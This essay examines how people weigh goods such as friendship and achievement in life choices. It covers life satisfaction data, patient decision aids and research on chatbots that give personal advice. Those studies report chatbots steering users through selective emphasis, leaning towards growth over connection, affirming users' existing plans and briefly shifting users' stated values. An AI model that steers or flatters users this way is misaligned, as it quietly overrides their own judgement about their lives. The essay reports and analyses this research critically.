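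Valuations based on life satisfaction ratings can differ widely from those based on stated preferences. HM Treasury describes research for the water company Anglian Water, which matched survey answers with records of actual floods. Sewage flooding inside a home was associated with a fall of 0.508 points in life satisfaction over six months. After several further steps to reach a value per property, this came to £145,220 at the WELLBY price. A survey asking people how much they would pay to reduce the risk implied a value of only £101,500. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. HM Treasury suggests that the gap arises because one method uses real floods and the other imaginary ones. People who have never experienced such flooding may not know how bad it is, in which case the ratings are the better guide.

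But people may also prefer something they don't expect to make them more satisfied. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested this in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. A national matching system uses these rankings to decide where each student will go. The students also reported how satisfied and how happy they expected to be at their preferred hospitals, and rated each one on features such as its prestige and the social life they would have there.

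The researchers then worked out two sets of trade-off rates between these features, one from the students' choices and one from their expected well-being. The two sets differed substantially. Expected life satisfaction came closer to the choices than expected happiness did, even when the researchers counted happiness over the rest of the students' lives. An index combining several measures of well-being came no closer than life satisfaction alone.

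Bad predictions, a common explanation for such gaps, can't explain this one, because the same people made the choices and gave the expected ratings at nearly the same time, with the same beliefs. A student could expect to be more satisfied at a hospital near home and still rank a more famous one first.

The choices don't necessarily show what was best for the students. Some may have ranked a hospital highly for the sake of a partner or their parents, or because they felt they could help more patients there. So the study shows that people consider more than expected satisfaction when they choose, but not how much of what else they consider is part of their own good.

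### A total, an ingredient or a proxy

A second study from 2014, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, treats life satisfaction as one of 136 aspects of life. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled the list from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that offered slightly more of some aspects and less of others. They used the choices to estimate how much a small increase in each aspect mattered compared with the rest.

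Happiness and life satisfaction both received high weights, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's own values. People did not simply choose whichever option had more life satisfaction, as they should have if it already summed up everything they care about. Most of them therefore apparently did not regard it as the total.

These weights have problems too. The choices were hypothetical, and the items overlap. Someone who is offered "more life satisfaction" may assume that her health or family life has also improved, and so give life satisfaction some of the weight that belongs to those items. The options also included benefits to other people, such as the happiness of one's family, which a person may value for the family's sake. And the published weights are averages, so the woman with the posting would again be relying on other people's priorities unless she answered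 the questions herself.

The evidence still fits poorly with the idea that life satisfaction is the overall value of a life. People accept less of it in exchange for other things, and they can rate their lives highly because they have stopped expecting much. Life satisfaction may be one prudential good among others. It seems good to look back on one's life with approval, and a person who achieves a great deal but thinks it was all worthless is missing something. But if life satisfaction is only one good, adding it to friendship and achievement risks counting those goods twice, since they are usually why people approve of their lives.

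Life satisfaction is easier to defend as a proxy, an indirect measure that usually rises and falls with what we care about. The institute's paper allows for this despite rejecting the life satisfaction theory of well-being, and quotes Haybron's observation that rival theories largely agree about which lives are better. A life that combines unemployment, loneliness and bad health goes badly by the standards of hedonism, by Fletcher's list and in the judgement of the person living it. A proxy is least reliable where the theories disagree, and they disagree most about choices between achievement and friendship.

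For the woman with the posting, other people's ratings are therefore most useful for correcting her expectations. If people who took similar postings were lonelier than they had predicted and stayed that way, she should lower the 3 she gave the posting for friendship, or at least stop hoping that it will rise. She can't learn from their ratings whether nine units of achievement would make up for the loneliness, because those people may have cared about achievement more or less than she does.

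## Chatbots asked for personal advice: the weights they apply

The woman choosing between a posting abroad and a job near home could ask a chatbot which to take. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, cite a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which nearly one in five Britons turned to AI for personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, estimate that up to 20 per cent of people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, regularly ask them for such advice.

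Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also studied whether people follow the advice. They asked 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5 per cent said they had followed its advice about hobbies. People followed advice about careers a little less often than advice about health. More than 60 per cent said they had followed advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences.

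Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off than the control group, who had discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and life satisfaction, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, and at the follow-up there was no clear difference. People who followed the advice did improve more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

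These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The study also can't show whether the chatbot balanced the goods in people's lives well. Three weeks is too short to find out whether a career was worth losing friends over, and a score based mostly on moods and symptoms would miss much of what the woman hopes to achieve abroad.

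### Where a weight can hide

Suppose the chatbot tells her to take the posting. On a weighted sum, that advice is right only if friendship has a weight below 1.25. This is true even if the reply contains no numbers and the model never calculated any.

A reply that recommends nothing can still favour one side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, imagine someone with a better-paid job offer in another city and a partner who prefers the city where they live now. A chatbot might give considerations on both sides and leave the choice to the person, but devote most of its reply to the career. It might also list salary, seniority, new skills and travel as four points and "less time with friends" as one. A user who gives each point equal attention would then give work four times as much as friendship. The user may also assume that the first point or the longest paragraph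 matters most.

The questions a chatbot doesn't ask can have the same effect. If it asks where she wants to be in five years but not how many close friends she would still have, it can't tell how much losing a friend would harm her.

An overly optimistic prediction from a chatbot can also have the same effect as lowering the weight on friendship. If the chatbot assures her that she will soon make new friends abroad, she may raise the posting's friendship score from 3 to 4. The posting then scores higher than the job near home as long as friendship's weight is below about 1.67. A woman who gives friendship a weight of 1.5 would therefore switch to the posting, believing that she had only corrected a prediction.

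A chatbot may skew a choice before the user starts weighing her options, because it helps decide which ones she considers. According to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), both people and chatbots giving mental health advice are far more likely to suggest adding activities than cutting back. Someone who feels lonely and overworked might hear about yoga and journaling but not about asking for shorter hours.

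People seem to check an AI's reasons to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But checking whether a chatbot's reasons are good often won't show her a hidden weight, because good reasons are often available for both options. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give the example of a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. A chatbot could recommend the time at home because being present is how a parent cares for children, or the promotion because the extra money will help to care for them in the long run. Both replies appeal to the parent's love for the children, so the parent can't learn from the reason alone how the chatbot weighed money against time.

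Park and colleagues tested how people respond to such replies. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In each dilemma two values conflicted, and the researchers assumed that a participant's values favoured the option matching the value they had scored higher. The first adviser recommended that option and appealed to that value. The second recommended the same option but appealed to the other value. The third recommended the opposite option but appealed to the participant's preferred value.

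Participants chose the third adviser 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. These differences are modest, since random choices would give each adviser a third, but the third adviser's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that starts from what they care about. If so, hearing familiar reasons could also make them less wary of advice that doesn't suit them. However, the researchers never asked participants which option they would take themselves. A parent who puts family first may have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the third adviser was agreeing with them.

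The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies first. They could also refuse all three advisers, and did so 12 per cent of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. All the tasks were hypothetical, but people seem to distinguish between hearing an adviser's view and letting it decide.

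### Working out weights from one-word answers

A single recommendation shows only whether a weight is above or below some threshold, such as 1.25. Researchers can learn more by collecting thousands of recommendations. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 real two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash to answer each with only "Option 1" or "Option 2".

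They also had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, and grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. For each broad value they calculated a win rate, which is the share of dilemmas in which a model chose that value over a particular rival, averaged over the three rivals. A value that wins as often as it loses has a win rate of 50 per cent.

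Benevolence and connection had the lowest win rate in all three models. The table shows how far it was behind exploration and growth, in percentage points.

| Forum | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's advice | 6.9 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| Men's advice | 16.2 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Career advice | 18.1 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Friendship advice | 33.7 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| All four | 12.5 | 15.9 | 19.9 |

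Only DeepSeek's result on the men's forum could easily be due to chance. The gap is widest on the friendship forum, where one might expect connection to do best. The estimates there are rough, though, because the men's and friendship forums together supplied fewer than 900 dilemmas. Swapping the order of the two options changed about one answer in thirteen, too few to explain the pattern.

A good's win rate depends on how much of each good is at stake as well as on the weights the model applies, so a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean a low weight. People often write to a friendship forum because a friendship is going badly. Suppose that in seven dilemmas out of ten, leaving an unreliable friend means losing one unit of connection and gaining two units of growth, while in the other three it means losing two and gaining one. A model that gave the two goods equal weight would still choose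 growth 70 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues don't measure these amounts, and they acknowledge that an option may involve several values, although their method allows only one. For instance, staying in a small town might offer both stability and old friends.

A better way to find a weight is to vary the amounts and see when the answer changes. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) did this for money and inconvenience. They told six models to act as an assistant who makes all of a user's decisions, and offered the user money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful electric shock. The models could answer only yes or no. They varied the payment from 10 cents to €1,000 and estimated the amount each model accepted half the time, which gives its trade-off rate between money and inconvenience.

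Both columns of prices below are for an hour's wait. In the first, the model decides for "the user", and in the second, the person asks directly for help with the decision.

| Model | Deciding for "the user" | Asked in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
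| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |

The highest price is about 55 times the lowest in the first column but only about seven times in the second, so the models disagreed much less when the question was worded as a person would ask it. Other small changes also affected the prices. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55 when it gave its reasoning before answering, and Llama's was about €1 in English but over €1,000 in Chinese. Most of the models also turned down some offers of free money, such as €1,000 for no wait. When asked why, they often replied that the offer was suspicious, which is reasonable in real life but makes the prices harder to interpret.

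All six models are now old, so these prices are a poor guide to what current chatbots would accept. The experiment is more useful as a warning about relying on forced one-word answers. Such answers are easy to count and can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a single conversation, but they exclude much of what a good adviser might do, such as asking a question, suggesting a third option or saying that the answer depends on the person. If a model's answer changes when it reasons first, a forced answer may not show which option it would recommend in a normal reply.

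### What changes in a conversation

Maier and colleagues compared a model's isolated answers with what it suggested to real people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

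When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. From the direct answers alone, one would have expected the chatbot to urge people to give everything away. A chatbot's direct answers and its advice could also differ on how to weigh a career against friendships, although the choice here was between oneself and other people, not between two goods in one life.

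The difference probably arose because the model adapted to the people it was talking to. The researchers judged that it affirmed what the person planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. If the woman mentions that she is leaning towards the posting, the weights in the chatbot's reply may be largely her own. She may want this, but she would be wrong to treat the reply as independent support for her view.

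Participants rated the chatbot much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but it had no clear effect on their donations. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with the chatbot reducing donations by as much as £10. Only 64 per cent of the people who talked to another participant believed they were talking to a human, which weakens the comparison with human advisers.

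This and the finding that three-quarters of people follow a chatbot's advice may both be true, because people can follow advice to do what they would have done anyway. Luettgau and colleagues can't tell how often this happened, because they had no comparison group of people who had the same kinds of problem but got no advice.

A chatbot may also influence people without giving any advice. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. One was about whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city when the person's partner liked living where they were. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values, on a scale from 1 to 6.

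For the second dilemma, three groups talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before writing. The researchers instructed the models to help people reason without recommending an action or advocating any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

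All three conversation groups shifted towards personal interests compared with the group that only read, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, which are small to medium effects. Participants gave more importance to things like their own success, while their concern for others fell little, if at all, in absolute terms. But if success comes to matter more to the woman and her friends matter as much as before, friendship still counts for less in her choice relative to success.

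The shift had almost disappeared after participants spent about six minutes on a third dilemma, which none of them discussed with a chatbot. So there is no sign that one conversation changes what people value for long, but it could still affect someone who accepts a job offer right after the chat. How much participants liked the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted, so a user's impression of a chatbot may be a poor warning of its influence.

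It is less clear that the models' own priorities caused the shift. People who had a conversation spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma, and nobody discussed it with another person. Talking through a stranger's career problem with anyone might make success seem more important for a while. The researchers also didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed their advice.

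Written dilemmas give everyone the same problem, so researchers can compare groups, but they leave out what people know about their own lives. The woman knows which friends would visit her abroad. She might be harder to influence than someone advising a stranger, or easier if she badly wants permission to leave. Short experiments also can't show what happens when a chatbot can draw on months of conversations. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o some personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and a chatbot in regular use may have far more of these details.

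### When a lean is a mistake

Some of these results are hard to defend on any view of what matters. The value of an hour of someone's time shouldn't depend on whether the question says "I" or "the user". Extra caution when the assistant makes the decision itself could justify a higher price, but for Gemini and DeepSeek the price was lower in that case. Wages might justify different prices in different languages, but not a jump from about €1 to over €1,000.

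A consistent preference for growth over connection is different, because it could be a reasonable view about how to live. Chen and colleagues take a win rate of 50 per cent as neutral, but there is no reason to think that good advice would favour each value equally often. They also don't report what people on the forums recommended, and even if the models disagreed with the forums, the forums might be wrong. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models higher overall than the most popular advice on Reddit. But they rated qualities such as warmth and effectiveness, not whether the advice gave friendship its proper weight.

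Evidence about people's lives supports both sides. If Levitt's coin-tossers are typical, advisers who favour change may help people who are too cautious. But in the life satisfaction figures that HM Treasury cites, lost family time counts for more than good promotion prospects. Both findings are averages, so neither is enough to determine what the woman should do.

If every weight for friendship from 1 to 1.5 is admissible, a chatbot that always uses 1 never recommends an option that is worse at every weight. A friend who tells everyone to take the posting is similar, and we would probably call that an opinion rather than an error. But people usually know what such a friend is like, and they can ask another friend who thinks differently. The three models that Chen and colleagues tested came from different companies but all leaned the same way, so a second chatbot may not offer a different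 view. A woman who, on reflection, gives friendship a weight of 1.5 should take the job near home. If every chatbot she asks uses a weight of 1, they will all recommend the posting, and their agreement may persuade her that she has misjudged the jobs when she only gives friendship more weight than they do.

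## Decision aids and AI advisers that leave the weighting to the person

Long before chatbots existed, surgeons who recommended one operation over another were weighing recovery time, appearance and risk on the patient's behalf, and the patient might not have noticed. Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos or websites meant to prevent this by describing the options and helping people work out which features matter most to them. According to NHS England's *Why decision support tools?*, its tools do not tell people what to do, put one option first, try to influence the decision or replace a conversation with a clinician.

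### An aid for breast cancer surgery

FAIR Health's *Early-Stage Breast Cancer Treatment Options* is for people choosing between two operations. A lumpectomy removes the cancer and some tissue around it, and weeks of radiation follow. A mastectomy removes the whole breast. Its table lists the main differences and similarities between the two operations.

| | Lumpectomy with radiation | Mastectomy |
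|---|---|---|
| Live 10 years or more | 65 to 83 in 100 | 66 to 80 in 100 |
| Cancer returns anywhere within 20 years | 29 to 36 in 100 | About 30 in 100 |
| Infection shortly after surgery | 2 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Return to usual activities | 2 days to 2 weeks | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Radiation | 5 days a week for 3 to 6 weeks | Sometimes needed |
| Appearance | A scar, and perhaps a smaller breast | A scar and a flat chest, unless the patient has reconstruction |

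People live about equally long after either operation, so the patient can set survival aside and compare the operations on everything else. Pleasure can be set aside in the same way in the choice between a posting abroad and a job near home.

The figures don't measure how much each difference matters to a patient. In Massachusetts General Hospital's *Breast Surgery Decision Quality Worksheet* (2010), patients rate from 0 to 10 how important it is to them to keep the breast, to remove the whole breast for peace of mind, and to avoid radiation. They then name the treatment they want. A patient who gives 9 to keeping her breast and 2 to the others has a clear reason to choose the lumpectomy, but if she gives all three an 8, she learns only that her choice is difficult.

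These ratings are not quite weights. We can't tell from an 8 for avoiding radiation whether the patient is thinking of three weeks of it or six, or how much else she would give up to avoid it. The ratings also depend on what she believes. If she wants a mastectomy for peace of mind because she thinks she will live longer, the survival figures should change her rating. But if she knows the figures and would still worry less after a mastectomy, her peace of mind is a real benefit, and nobody else can say how much it should count.

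### What the trials found

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 randomised trials of these aids for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The trials involved 107,698 people and 71 decisions, and compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | People with an aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
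|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling unclear about personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

The first outcome is the most relevant to weighing, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* reports only moderate confidence in the finding, because few of the trials measured this outcome. Part of the improvement may come from better information. A patient who learns that both operations lead to similar survival might change her choice without weighing anything differently.

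The lack of any difference in regret is harder to interpret. The aids may not have led people to better choices, or most patients may come to accept whichever treatment they had. Stacey and colleagues also call for more research on whether people stick with the option they chose.

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, looked separately at the part of an aid in which people work out what matters to them, such as a worksheet, a ranking exercise or a structured conversation. They found 43 trials that compared such an exercise with no exercise or with a different one. In the 11 trials with usable data on whether choices matched people's stated values, the exercises prevented about 4 mismatched choices for every 100 people (confidence interval 2 to 6). They also made people feel slightly less conflicted. The small effect on choices fits the idea that much of an aid's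 benefit comes from the information it gives, although the two reviews used different measures and sets of trials.

Exercises that ended with a calculation did best. In these, people rate what matters to them, and a model then shows how well each option fits their ratings. As Witteman and colleagues recognise, this result is somewhat circular, because the researchers check whether people choose the option that matches their ratings, and the exercise has just shown them which option that is. A patient who gave careless ratings and followed the calculation would count as a success.

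The ratings can depend on the exercise. In one trial that Witteman and colleagues include, about 600 men were considering screening for prostate cancer. Men who chose between hypothetical tests became slightly less likely to call the risk of dying the most important feature, while men who rated and ranked the features gave that risk more importance. Neither exercise changed how many intended to have the screening. So people don't always bring fixed weights to an exercise. Eighteen of the 43 trials involved imaginary decisions, such as choosing surgery for a cancer the participants didn't have.

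### Letting users set the weights

The Better Life Index, which the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) launched in 2011, applies a similar idea to countries. It scores them on eleven topics, including income, health, community and work-life balance. Users decide how much each topic counts, whereas the Human Development Index uses weights set by its designers. A user can raise the weight on community and watch one country overtake another. She learns more from seeing the weight at which this happens than from any single ranking.

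The tool's designers made some of the decisions. Users can't add a twelfth topic. Life satisfaction is also one of the eleven, so a user may count health or income twice without intending to. If the woman with the posting had a similar tool for her two jobs, she could find the weight at which their ranking reverses, but she would still have to decide which weight to use.

### Returning a list instead of an answer

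Engineers face the same problem when they build a system with several goals. Wang (2025) describes two standard methods in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. The first is the weighted sum. A self-driving car, for instance, scores each possible path for safety, comfort and progress, and takes the path with the best weighted total. The second method, Pareto optimisation, doesn't require weights. It removes any option if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and returns the rest.

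Wang illustrates the second method with donated livers. Sharing them over a wider area gives the sickest patients fairer access but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, identified those that couldn't be improved in one respect without a loss in another, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

The woman could use either of two lists. One contains every option that survives the Pareto test, and the other contains only the options that rank first in a weighted sum under some set of weights. The lists differ once we include two of her earlier options, the job in a city two hours away and the duller job near home. All four jobs bring 5 units of pleasure.

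| | Achievement | Friendship | Survives the Pareto test | First at some weight for friendship | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting abroad | 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes, below 1.25 | 135 |
| Job near home | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes, above 1.25 | 140 |
| City job | 6 | 5.2 | Yes | No | 156 |
| Duller job near home | 3.8 | 7 | No | No | 133 |

The city job never comes first in a weighted sum, but it has the highest product when the scores are multiplied, so someone who values balance might think it the best of the four. An adviser that lists only the options that come first under some set of weights would leave it out, because it assumes, without telling her, that the goods in a life add up.

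The Pareto test avoids that assumption but rules out very few options. Wang points out that it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. To produce a useful list, an adviser has to know at least roughly which weights are reasonable.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that such lists only postpone the weighing, because a system that has to act must select one option. It can use an implicit weight, pick arbitrarily or ask a human every time, and Spizzirri thinks asking every time can't work on a large scale. This objection is serious for a system that moderates millions of posts or drives a car. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives career advice, because the chatbot doesn't need to act and the person who should decide is already in the conversation.

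### Narrowing the weights by asking

An adviser can also ask questions to find out which weights a person accepts. Witteman and colleagues describe adaptive conjoint analysis, in which people rate sets of features and each new set depends on their earlier answers.

A simple version for the woman could start with a wide range of weights for friendship, from 0.5 to 2.5. The adviser asks whether she would give up three units of achievement for two of friendship. If she would, her weight for friendship is above 1.5, and she should take the job near home. If she wouldn't, the adviser asks whether she would give up one unit of achievement for one of friendship. If she says yes, her weight is between 1 and 1.5.

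The next question should split this range at 1.25 by asking whether she would give up five units of achievement for four of friendship, which is the choice she came with. Questions about trade-offs can settle the matter quickly for someone whose weight is far from the point where the ranking of the options reverses, but someone near that point ends up facing her original choice again.

Trials of the method in medicine had mixed results. Among 208 people with knee arthritis, it reduced how conflicted they felt but took more mental effort. It reduced regret among 743 people with prostate cancer, but not among 374 women choosing a treatment for abnormal bleeding.

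### When the honest answer is "I can't say"

Wang's main argument is that systems built to find the best option can't recognise incommensurability. A weighted sum produces a complete ranking whatever the options are. The Pareto test keeps both jobs on the list whether the woman finds them incommensurable, thinks them equally good or clearly prefers one. A system's uncertainty doesn't reveal incommensurability either, because giving each job a 50 per cent chance of being the right answer could mean a tie or a lack of information.

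Wang's possible solution is to give a system several sets of weights and have it count one option as better than another only if it scores higher under every set. This is the same idea as a range of admissible weights. A small improvement to the posting therefore need not settle the choice, but someone still has to decide which weights to include.

Wang's argument is mainly about systems that make decisions themselves. Chatbots differ because, on Wang's view, a language model that discusses the posting is predicting text, not weighing the woman's friendships. But an adviser can discover that she finds the choice hard without finding it hard itself. It can ask whether slightly better pay would decide it for her. If she says no, she probably doesn't think the jobs are equally good. Her answer doesn't show why she can't rank them, but it does show that the adviser shouldn't recommend the posting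 just because it has a small advantage.

Developers often give people no way to express this kind of conflict. A common way to teach an AI system what people value is to show them two options at a time and require them to choose one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what this misses. A standard model for such data, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

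*chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a one-half chance of being chosen. It therefore treats someone torn between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers like someone choosing whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Flanigan and Si call the first state conflict and the second indifference. They represent a person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options, and they don't combine these rankings into one score.

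In simulations, a learning system made large errors on some measures and modest ones on others when simulated people resolved conflicts between their priorities in ways that differed from its assumptions. When they could report being undecided, the system learned their preferences from considerably fewer questions. An honest "I can't say" is informative because it shows that the options are close or that two priorities conflict.

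A second problem remains even if people can always answer, because some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si's examples are about fairness, such as wanting a rule for automated vehicles not to harm one group disproportionately. A similar problem can arise within one life. A woman may not mind working any particular Saturday but not want to work every Saturday. If an adviser asks her about one Saturday at a time, she might choose work each time, and the adviser couldn't tell from her answers that she objects to the result.

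Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give another reason to let people report that they can't compare two options. They study a formal game in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to learn, and can either act or defer to her. Earlier work on this game found that the robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and regards her as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a human who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational, because she may choose differently on different occasions.

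So if the woman picks the posting on Monday and the job near home on Thursday, a system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat one answer as a mistake. It might then defer to her less, although she has made no mistake. This result comes from a mathematical model and doesn't show that current chatbots reason this way. But the headset experiments at St Andrews are consistent with it, since indecisive people contradicted themselves much less when they were free not to choose. However, if a system accepts "I can't say" as an answer, some people will use it to avoid thinking.

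### Instructions from the developers

AI companies publish documents on how their models should treat such choices. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. OpenAI, in its Model Spec of February 2025, forbids its models to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or omission.

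OpenAI's rule seems to cover a reply that lists four points about the woman's career and one about her friends, but only if the model has an agenda. The leanings researchers have measured in chatbots may come from training rather than from an agenda. Anthropic's two instructions can also conflict. If the woman has nearly decided on the posting and the model predicts that she will be lonely, caring about her well-being is a reason to press the point and respecting her decision is a reason not to. Spizzirri makes this objection to written principles in general, arguing that an instruction to be both helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, similarly think that plain text leaves too much open because it doesn't commit anyone to a view of what values are or how they fit together.

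### A specimen reply

Suppose the woman has given a chatbot her scores for both jobs and said that any weight for friendship from 1 to 1.5 seems reasonable to her. A reply that left the weighing to her might read like this:

> You expect to enjoy life equally in both jobs, so you are choosing between five more units of achievement abroad and four more units of friendship at home. The posting is ahead if a unit of friendship matters to you less than 1.25 times as much as a unit of achievement, and the job near home is ahead if it matters more than that. Both are within the range you gave me, so your scores don't settle it. When you or a close friend last moved away, how close were you two years later? You gave friendship abroad a 3. If your answer makes you think it should be a 4, the posting is ahead across your whole range. If it should be a 2, the job near home is ahead unless you give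 friendship the lowest weight in your range, where they tie. If 3 still seems right, I can't show that either job is better, and you could reasonably take either. I counted only achievement, friendship and pleasure, and left out your health, your family and whether you could come back if you were unhappy. I also assumed that losing a friend matters as much when you have few friends as when you have many. There may be other options too, such as a shorter posting.

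The chatbot asks about a fact because another question about the woman's weights would probably lead back to the original choice. She also knows the answer, which the chatbot doesn't have. If she would have 2 units of friendship abroad, the posting leads by 5 − 5*w*, where *w* is the weight of friendship. The options tie when *w* is 1, and the posting falls behind when *w* is greater than 1.

The reply relies on scores that few people would have ready. Without them, an adviser could make the same point by saying that the posting makes sense only if what she would achieve there matters more to her than seeing her friends every week.

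### Who chooses what to compare

Even a reply without a recommendation depends on somebody's choice of what to include. Option Grid's *Breast cancer* (2017), an aid that expired in 2019, compares the two breast operations under different headings from FAIR Health's. Under recovery, it gives the same answer for both: most women are home within 24 hours. FAIR Health gives the time before people return to their usual activities, which is up to two weeks after a lumpectomy and three to six weeks after a mastectomy. A woman who can't afford a month off work would see a large difference between the operations in FAIR Health's aid and none in Option Grid's, although both aids may be accurate.

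Option Grid also states that 20 in 100 women may need another operation after a lumpectomy, while FAIR Health mentions the possibility without a number. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't make a list of features neutral. Such aids can still be useful. Dartmouth researchers found that both Option Grid and a version of it with pictures led to more shared decision making, according to observers and patients.

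Edelman and colleagues apply the same point to questions. An adviser could ask about endless trade-offs, and choosing a few requires some prior idea of what people value. The specimen reply is open to this objection. It includes a question about the 3 for friendship abroad but not about the 9 for achievement, which may be just as doubtful. If the achievement score fell to 8, the job near home would be ahead at every weight above 1. A chatbot that always questioned the friendship score and never the achievement score could favour one side without stating any weights.

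The adviser could first ask her what she cares about and which of her scores she is least sure of. This would reduce its influence but not remove it, since she may forget something important and rely on the adviser to mention it. The last paragraph of the reply partly remedies this, because she can object to an omission only if she knows about it.

### Too much to consider

A reply that mentioned every relevant good, risk and alternative would be unreadable. Decision aids in medical trials seem to have mostly avoided this problem. Stacey and colleagues found that using an aid during a consultation added only about a minute and a half, and that people with aids knew more and felt clearer about their values. But designers had carefully selected what went into those aids, whereas a chatbot can produce twenty considerations in a few seconds.

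More discussion can also be unpleasant. Witteman and colleagues include a trial, with 99 people who had advanced cancer, of open discussion about what mattered to them. The discussion improved communication but increased distress, and it had no effect on how conflicted people felt. Witteman and colleagues add that people don't always want to deliberate carefully about a decision. These are reasons to ask one question at a time and stop when the answer can no longer change the result, but they are weaker reasons to leave out the threshold, which takes only a sentence to state.

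### When she wants a recommendation

Some people will find the specimen reply frustrating because they have already thought about both sides and want to know what someone else would do. In another trial in Witteman and colleagues' review, 90 men who imagined that they had early prostate cancer preferred rating exercises that ended with a summary of how the options fitted their ratings to exercises without one. Wanting such a summary is different from wanting an adviser's opinion, but both suggest that people don't always want to finish the weighing alone.

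NHS England's tools can avoid recommending anything partly because a clinician is there to help, but someone asking a chatbot may have nobody else to ask. Refusing to answer wouldn't guarantee neutrality, since conversations with chatbots that gave no recommendation still shifted people's reported values for a while.

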